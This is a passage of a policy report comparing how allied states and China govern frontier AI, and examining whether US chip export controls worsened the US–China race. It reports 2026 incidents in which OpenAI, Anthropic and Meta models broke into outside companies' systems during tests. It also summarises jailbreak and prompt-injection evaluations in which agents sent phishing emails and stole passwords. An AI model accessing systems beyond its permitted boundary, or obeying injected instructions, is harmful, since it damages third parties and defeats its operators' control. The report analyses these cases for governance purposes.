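The time gained through export controls is less useful if the states that keep frontier compute handle their own models carelessly. The non-proliferation argument depends on two assumptions, that these states are careful and that excluded states would be less so. There is some evidence for the second. Chinese models comply with malicious requests far more readily than leading American ones, and Chinese developers publish less about the dangers. But the worst known cases of loss of control in 2026 happened at American companies, and the allied states have very different laws.

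| Test | European Union | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law on frontier safety | Yes | Only in some states | None specific to frontier models | Registration and labelling, aimed mainly at content |
| Testing before release | Developers must test, and regulators can demand access | Voluntary, on unpublished terms | Voluntary, by a government institute | Compulsory for public services, mainly for forbidden content |
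| Power to stop a release | Yes, within the EU | Yes, through export law | No specific power | Yes, for public services |
| Developers' published safety evaluations | Few frontier developers | Regular from the top three, patchy elsewhere | Few frontier developers | 3 of 13 leading laboratories in 2025 |
| Security of model weights | The law requires it | California makes developers describe it | No specific law | Many developers publish their weights |
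| Known serious loss-of-control incidents in 2026 | None | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | None | None |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google, so the table counts it as American.

### European law and American companies

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules. According to European Commission guidance, developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are building one, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks it creates. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model's weights.

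These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

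The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took well over that number and that Kimi K2.5, which performs about as well, took fewer. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but a compute threshold will tend to miss developers that catch up using less compute.

The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement arm, also needs enough staff to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

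Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 led to the first test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office considered the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December.

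It is unclear whether the law applies. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers models a company is still testing. If they are right, the strongest law in any allied state doesn't cover the stage at which these failures happened.

### American promises

The United States has most of the frontier developers but no federal law on frontier safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the European Commission could fine a company with $30 billion in annual revenue up to $900 million.

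SB 53 doesn't let California block a release. It also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a model that merely breaks into another company's servers may not qualify. But plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over one of the summer's break-ins cite the law to argue that the company can't defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

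Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes this law and criticizes the federal government for its secrecy. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, but the administration has not published the framework. The think tank describes the result as a de facto secret licensing system. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, and the government used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks.

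The US government can therefore stop a release, but outsiders can't check what standard it applies or whether it treats companies alike. The framework also exempts Chinese open-weight models, so an American developer faces more restrictions in the United States than a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

After the summer's incidents, the White House turned to self-regulation. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The one-page document has four main commitments, in Duball's account and that of Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*:

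- Companies adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- Staff responsible for oversight have enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems.
- Outside evaluators assess the controls.
- An independent committee of each company's board reviews progress.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. Amodei signed it and called it only a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a route to self-regulation but thought it left other questions open.

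The companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by the same date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the company.

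Britain relies on expertise more than on law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation and publishes what it learns. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that in 2023 the best models could do hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. This record is useful to every government, including those outside the alliance, but a developer could weaken it by no longer cooperating.

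### What China checks

China checks AI services before release more systematically than the United States does. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the mainland public has had to assess the service's security and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

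These rules mainly cover what people might read, so a model can avoid every forbidden political topic and still help someone write malware. The registration rules also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, so they would probably have missed an incident like OpenAI's. The EU's law may have missed that incident too.

The main Chinese document on catastrophic risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ["AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"], 2026). One of its five principles is preventing loss of control. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can predict or control. An appendix covers the risks of agents.

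The framework is not legally binding, but regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, as Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Chinese companies therefore have good reason to take it seriously, and voluntary guidance may carry more weight in China than in the United States. But the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but added no legal requirements.

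In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control" at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up. The Center for American Progress suggests that self-interest is a reason to believe him, since an AI system causing chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

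China also has less public testing. Its counterpart to the British and American institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, according to a Carnegie Endowment study (2025). Another Chinese body, CAICT, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found serious risks but that CAICT anonymized most of the published results. The public therefore usually can't find out which models are dangerous, though Chinese regulators may know.

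### How developers compare

Supporters of chip controls often quote the finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and American models with 8%. It comes from CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The testers worded the requests using a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' safeguards, and the 94% was for R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that AI agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow hidden instructions meant to divert them from their task. In the simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

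The test was not politically neutral. The Trump administration's AI plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced that the results showed American AI "dominates". The testers also ran the weights of DeepSeek's models themselves instead of using DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. They couldn't have done the same with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are secret. CAISI may therefore have tested DeepSeek's models without filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service, while the American models kept theirs. For non-proliferation, though, it is right to test the bare weights, because anyone can download them.

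Other testers got similar results. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on the original R1, and all of them worked, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 2026, is better at spotting obvious threats. It refused every harmful request that testers made directly in *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI. But attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and a jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

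All three tests covered the same Chinese company. Anthropic cites an independent assessment of a second, Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 model refused dangerous requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far less often than American models did. Anthropic credited three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories with publishing safety evaluations, but none of the three had published results on those weapons.

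Anthropic's count shows that Chinese developers are less open, which matters in itself because other countries can't prepare for dangers they don't hear about. The count is weaker evidence that they do less testing, because a laboratory can test a model without publishing the results. Anthropic also gave no matching count for American developers, and it competes with the Chinese companies and campaigns for chip controls.

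The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it applies the same criteria to American and Chinese companies. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. The index's December 2025 edition put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, followed by a second group of Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). No company scored better than C+. The reviewers credited both xAI and Z.ai with revealing more about how they assess risks. They also found that even where companies commissioned outside reviews, these were "far from independent".

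The index consists of expert judgements and gives a lot of weight to disclosure. Still, it suggests that the large gap is between three American companies and everyone else. If the US government moved chips from DeepSeek to xAI, these grades would offer little evidence that safety had improved much.

Chinese practice also seems to be changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that 13 Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety. In autumn 2026, Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China* that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Their organisation, Concordia AI, tests models from both countries and found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

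### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that, during a test, some of its strongest models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test and wrongly believed they could not reach the outside world. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In August, Meta said its AI had also hacked another company. Nobody has reported anything as serious from a Chinese developer.

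Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue". The models were looking for ways through a computer system, as their operators had told them to, and the operators had failed to enforce a boundary. The incident is still worrying on this account and, if anything, more clearly a failure of governance, because people had switched off safeguards in an environment they had not properly sealed. According to Duball's summary, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI's management had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

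OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their internal safeguards. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster asked in a post whether the United States should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress answered that much of this was already under way. But China's objection still has merit, because the audits in the accord are voluntary and those in Illinois don't start until 2028.

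American developers could have more accidents than others without being the most careless in the world. Their models are the most capable, so they can break out of environments that would contain a weaker model. In July's tests, for example, even Kimi K3 lacked the hardest hacking skill that the best closed models had. American companies also have far more chips on which to run agents, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

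Laboratories in allied states also disclose more than Chinese ones, partly because their customers, courts and newspapers make secrecy difficult. If each serious incident at a Chinese laboratory had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, there would be a 51% chance that three such incidents all remained secret. The lack of any known Chinese case is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

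The comparison should become fairer over time. If Chinese models trail by four to fourteen months, they will match July's American models between November 2026 and September 2027. It could take longer, because the models in the July incidents were internal and may have been more advanced than any on sale. Chinese laboratories will then face the same containment problem, but they will be able to learn from others' failures.

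This selection effect makes American developers look less careless, but it helps the safety case less than one might expect. If an American laboratory is three times as careful as a Chinese one, but its models can escape in ten times as many ways, it will still have more than three times as many incidents. A policy that keeps the most capable models in allied states also keeps the most dangerous mistakes there. Those states therefore need to be much better at containment than the countries they exclude, and there is no evidence in the record of 2026 that they are.

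### Why other states are left out

The claim that governance doesn't matter to the policy is hard to defend in the case of China. For most other excluded or restricted states, the US government's stated concern is that chips will be diverted to China or to someone else who should not have them.

The November 2026 rule restricted shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries because of the risk of diversion. It made no finding about how they regulate AI. Singapore has its own AI safety institute and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so it would be a reasonable place to put a cluster by the standards in this comparison. The exemption for American-owned data centres in these countries suggests that the US government's trust in the owner outweighs its doubts about local law.

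In the Gulf, the two concerns are harder to separate. Opponents of exporting large clusters there fear that a host government would steal model weights or seize the site. These fears are about governance, but they concern the government's intentions more than its AI regulations. On safety policy, the Emirati company G42 compares well with many rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve companies with published policies for handling severe risks, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Naver of South Korea. A published policy is weak evidence of how a company behaves, but this is also true for the American companies.

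The United Arab Emirates has also gained access to more advanced chips, while Singapore has become more restricted, though neither country had first changed how it governs AI. Preventing diversion to China is a legitimate reason to control exports if one wants China to have fewer chips. The safety benefit of restricting Malaysia or Singapore then depends entirely on the case for restricting China.

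### Is alliance a good proxy?

Governments can't inspect every laboratory, so they use proxies, and alliance is a partly useful one. The best American developers guard against misuse better than the Chinese developers that outsiders have tested, and people in allied states are more likely to learn when something has gone wrong. These differences give the non-proliferation argument some support in China's case, particularly while Chinese developers publish the weights of models with weak safeguards.

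Whether a state is allied is a poor guide to most other aspects of how safely it governs frontier AI. The EU and the United States are both on the allied side, but the EU has binding rules for frontier models while the American federal government has promises. Meta and xAI scored closer to Chinese companies than to Anthropic. Rules also change faster than alliances. The EU's enforcement powers, the American accord and China's latest framework all date from August and September 2026.

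Allied status is weakest as a proxy for safe governance on containment, where the year's most serious failures occurred, and for friendly countries that Washington considers a diversion risk. A company in Singapore would need a licence for its chips even if it let auditors in, whereas an American company would keep its chips after turning them away.

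## Have the controls made the US–China race worse?

Critics of the chip controls say the rules intensify the race that supporters hope to calm. They argue that each new rule convinces Beijing that Washington wants to hold China down. China then spends more on its own chips, retaliates where the United States is vulnerable, and sees little point in discussing safety with a government that is trying to cripple its AI industry. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, made the fullest version of this case in a 2025 Cairo Review essay. He argued that American policy had blocked an international safety regime and would continue to do so, because no guardrails can work worldwide without China. He also feared that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to superhuman AI built on Taiwanese chips.

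Supporters expect the opposite. Controls widen the American lead, they argue, and a developer who is far ahead has less reason to cut corners.

Both effects could be real. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, a control that doubles the lead makes the race safer only if enmity between the teams less than doubles.

The critics are describing the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. A state does something to protect itself. Its rival can't be sure of its motives, assumes the worst and prepares in turn, and the first state takes those preparations as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, even if neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Chip controls are hard to read in this way because the same chips serve weapons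 designers, hospitals and online shops. American officials may want only to slow China's military, but Chinese officials see that the rule slows civilian work too. However, the dilemma assumes that both states mainly want security, and reassurance won't help if one of them wants to dominate the other.

### What followed each change in the rules

| Date | US change | What China did | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
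| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Complained to the World Trade Organization in December | Biden and Xi met in November |
| October 2023 | Lower performance limits for chips | Announced export licences for graphite three days later | In November the leaders agreed to hold AI talks |
| December 2024 | 140 more companies on the Entity List, more tools controlled | Banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US the next day | Biden left office in January |
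| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Had begun licensing seven rare earths 11 days earlier, after new US tariffs | Trade talks in May |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Summoned Nvidia over security and discouraged purchases | Trade talks continued |
| September 2025 | Entity List extended to majority-owned affiliates | Announced much wider rare-earth controls in October | Truce on 30 October |
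| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | Held up purchases | Summit in May |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Threatened countermeasures the next day | Summit three days after the rule |

The evidence of retaliation is strongest for December 2024, when China responded within a day and aimed its ban at the United States alone. It is weaker for spring 2025. The Cairo Review essay counts the rare-earth measures among China's responses to the controls, but Beijing announced the April licensing requirements two days after President Trump's worldwide tariffs and before the restriction on the H20 became public.

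Chinese retaliation changed American policy in autumn 2025. China's October rules would have required licences even for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over foreign chips made with American tools. Xi told Trump that month that the two countries should avoid "a vicious cycle of mutual retaliation", according to Fortune (2025). Under the truce they reached, Washington delayed its affiliates rule until 10 November 2026, Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports. In return, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) states, China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left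 unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang described the Chinese concession more modestly, as a suspension until November 2026.

China has since begun to build its own AI controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Foreign governments now find Beijing's motives as hard to judge as Beijing finds Washington's. The draft came three weeks after a friendly summit, and no new American chip rule preceded it, so it is weak evidence of direct retaliation.

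### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

China's chip programme began long before the controls. The government set up a national investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion (about $47 billion). The second fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have held about 300 billion yuan. The controls might explain the remaining 44 billion, or roughly $6 billion.

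This estimate is crude because it rests on only three funds and leaves out the tax breaks, cheap loans and local government support that China also gives chipmakers. Washington restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, so American pressure may also explain part of the second fund. Still, the controls of October 2022 don't explain the whole third fund, which was part of a decade of rising investment.

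The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers more by giving them customers. AI companies that would have bought Nvidia's chips had to try Huawei's, and their engineers had to make the software work. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* summarizes this argument, which Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang made. Huang had a motive to make it because he wanted to sell chips in China, but the mechanism is still plausible.

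Beijing did not welcome looser controls, which suggests that the controls were not the main reason for China's self-reliance. The Commerce Department had reportedly licensed some buyers of H200 chips, but none had been delivered by May 2026, which CSIS attributed to Communist Party restrictions on purchases. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina that earlier offers had been "effectively dead on arrival" because officials were arguing over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence. She added that China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, especially for work that domestic ones couldn't do. By 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

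Critics can reply that the earlier controls had already taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, so the damage continues even after the rules are lifted, and supporters that Beijing would have protected Huawei from Nvidia whatever Washington did. The H200 episode fits both explanations. It fits less well with the hope that chip sales will keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing can choose not to depend on it.

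### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the visit, the United States imposed new sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries, and a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

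The two leaders agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. They did not settle whether to extend the truce, and the US trade representative said they hadn't discussed chip controls. China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS published its analysis the following week.

Lee thought Anthropic's Mythos had helped put AI on the agenda. Chinese officials first treated its hacking ability as hype or as a pretext for restrictions. Later they worried that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed. This gives some support to the view that an American lead gets Beijing to negotiate. But Lee also expected China to speed up its work on AI agents while it discussed rules for them, which is what the security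 dilemma predicts.

BIS restated its licence requirement for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies two weeks after the May summit, and preparations for the next one went ahead. Delegations discussed AI on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, in exchanges that Chinese state media called candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced two results on AI, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, described:

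- A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" will discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November.
- A direct channel will let the two governments communicate about serious AI incidents.

The White House also said that both sides would use Trump's term, "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said more cautiously that it respected the American wording. The governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027 and agreed to recommend lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way, and China promised to buy American coal (The News International, *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?*, 2026; Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

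Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks. The governments delivered the first, an emergency line, and part of the third, a regular working group. They did not announce the think tank's other main proposals, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI and a commitment to publish research on controlling AI models. They also announced no limit on training.

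Both governments then spoke warmly about the dialogue. On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

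Six days later the United States issued the remote-access rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as a message that America's best chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's foreign ministry was asked the same day about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and it objected to closed and exclusive circles. China's commerce ministry responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November. It accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and departing from the leaders' consensus, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

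Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two talked for an hour. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI must remain under human control.

Bessent said the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said once that it covered "any military decisions" and once that it covered major operations. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* recounts, so the Shenzhen agreement extended an existing principle. Bessent announced no way to check compliance. He said the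 H200 was still the best chip China could buy. The two leaders left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to a meeting in Miami in mid-December.

### Cooperation and containment at once

Amodei published the first of his pacing essays, which also called for tighter chip controls, two weeks before the September summit. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington seeks "technological hegemony" in the field, and noted that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as American policy.

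Global Times, a state newspaper, gathered three Chinese researchers who accused Amodei of wanting cooperation and containment at the same time. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei admits that pacing AI will eventually require China's help, yet wants to slow China down and openly seeks a wider American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The tension they describe is real, even though the newspaper chose who spoke, and the US government now faces it too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote-access rule. The Treasury Secretary also leads the American side in the AI talks.

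The United States can consistently want both chip controls and an AI agreement with China. During the Cold War, it and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom, and Washington and Moscow still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. But CoCom did not control the missiles that the treaties limited, and by the 1970s the Soviet Union had about as many of them as the United States. An AI agreement would limit training, which the chip controls already restrict for China alone.

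The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other as long as they recognize that losing control of AI would hurt them both. The Chinese Communist Party probably thinks its own laboratories are under control, so it may most fear an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Beijing would then want to know what Washington is doing about that danger, however much it resents the chip controls.

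The incident channel supports this argument, because two governments that distrust each other created it within months of the summer's break-ins. But the channel requires little of either side. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Shared interest can get two rivals to exchange warnings, but to accept a limit on training, each would also have to believe that the other was keeping to it.

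Chip controls could also make it harder for the two countries to agree on what to limit. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published two conditions for discussing AI rules, one of which was that the two sides separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress thought this was a sensible place to start. Separating them is harder when American politicians defend a chip rule as both a security measure and a way to win a race in the same statement, as Moolenaar did.

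### The story of a race

Some critics object less to the controls than to the language around them. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, distinguishes three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like defeat and rivals look like enemies. A real race can lead developers to neglect safety, and victory can concentrate power in the winner's hands.

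In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little good evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence for a decisive advantage over the United States. He wrote that American companies and officials nonetheless used the supposed race to argue against regulation and for faster development, and that China might respond by starting to race.

The Cairo Review essay quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

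The competition is easier to see now than in 2025, since Chinese models trail American ones by months and both governments say they want to lead. That doesn't show that Beijing wants superintelligence for strategic dominance, the claim Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed. But calling the race a fiction is no longer enough to rule out serious Chinese competition with American developers.

Race talk doesn't rise and fall with the controls. The president whose administration allowed H200 sales to China told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins". A government could also tighten controls while citing only a narrow concern about misuse. If race talk causes much of the damage, officials could tone it down without selling China any chips.

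### What the record can still rule out

The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because several other things happened over the same four years. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, and it would have set off a commercial race under any export policy. Tariffs were also imposed and lifted during this period, so a concession in a truce may have been made in exchange for something other than a change in the chip rules. Disputes over Taiwan disrupt talks too. Beijing suspended military contacts in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited the island and two months before the first chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2023 that China often withholds such contacts to protest against something unrelated and then offers to restore them as a concession. Causation can also run the other way, since Washington tends to tighten its rules after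 China makes progress.

Even so, the controls do not make talks on AI impossible. Biden and Xi agreed to hold such talks a month after the controls were tightened in October 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) welcomed the agreement in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*. The incident channel of September 2026 contradicts at least the strong form of Triolo's prediction that American policy would preclude progress. He could still be right that the controls keep the talks shallow, because the two governments have yet to agree on anything that would slow either of them down.

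The controls carry a risk of escalation. China's December 2024 mineral export ban is hard to explain without them, and a year later its dominance in rare earths helped lead Washington to shelve a rule.

American leaders' statements don't show the calming effect that supporters of the controls predict. On 8 September 2026, after almost four years of controls, Bessent dismissed the idea of slowing down, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." ABC News reports that AI executives also cite Chinese competition as a reason for urgency. Sam Altman, however, slowed OpenAI's work that month and said that competitive pressure didn't justify recklessness. The pressure might have been worse if China had had more chips, but a lead of several months hasn't convinced the US government that it can wait.

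The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and data centres with Chinese customers need licences by 17 February. If China retaliates over remote access but keeps to the rest of the truce, the cause of the retaliation will be easier to identify than it was in 2025.

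## Were US chip controls driven by security or commerce?

In November 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Critics have made similar accusations since the first chip controls, saying that the United States talks about security while protecting its economic lead. Supporters answer that the controls have cost American chipmakers billions of dollars, so they are unlikely to be meant to protect those companies.

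But "commerce" covers several motives that conflict. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China. American AI developers and cloud companies may earn more if their Chinese rivals have fewer chips. The Treasury gains if it takes a cut of the sales. Almost any rule will enrich one of these and hurt another, so a single winner or loser proves little. Five questions, taken together, give better evidence:

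1. What did officials say the rule was for? They can claim anything, so their words count most when they admit to something awkward.
2. Do the items covered match the stated danger? A rule that goes far beyond the danger, or misses much of it, probably has another purpose too.
3. Who gained and lost money? A government that makes its own leading companies poorer probably isn't acting for their sake.
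4. What did Washington accept in return for loosening the rule?
5. Did the rule bend when the danger had not changed?

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave mainly military reasons for the first controls. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations, and track its own citizens. It did not cite loss of control or slowing a race as reasons. If the stated reasons were sincere, they support keeping dangerous capabilities from the Chinese government, but they don't support the arguments from coordination or slack.

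Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had announced a broader aim. The United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, he said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). For advanced chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This aim has no clear limit, unlike a rule against a military danger, which can cover only the chips that make the weapons possible. Under a policy of maximizing a lead, any improvement in Chinese computing is a loss, even if only an online shop benefits. Sullivan also said that keeping America's technological edge was both a domestic and a national security issue.

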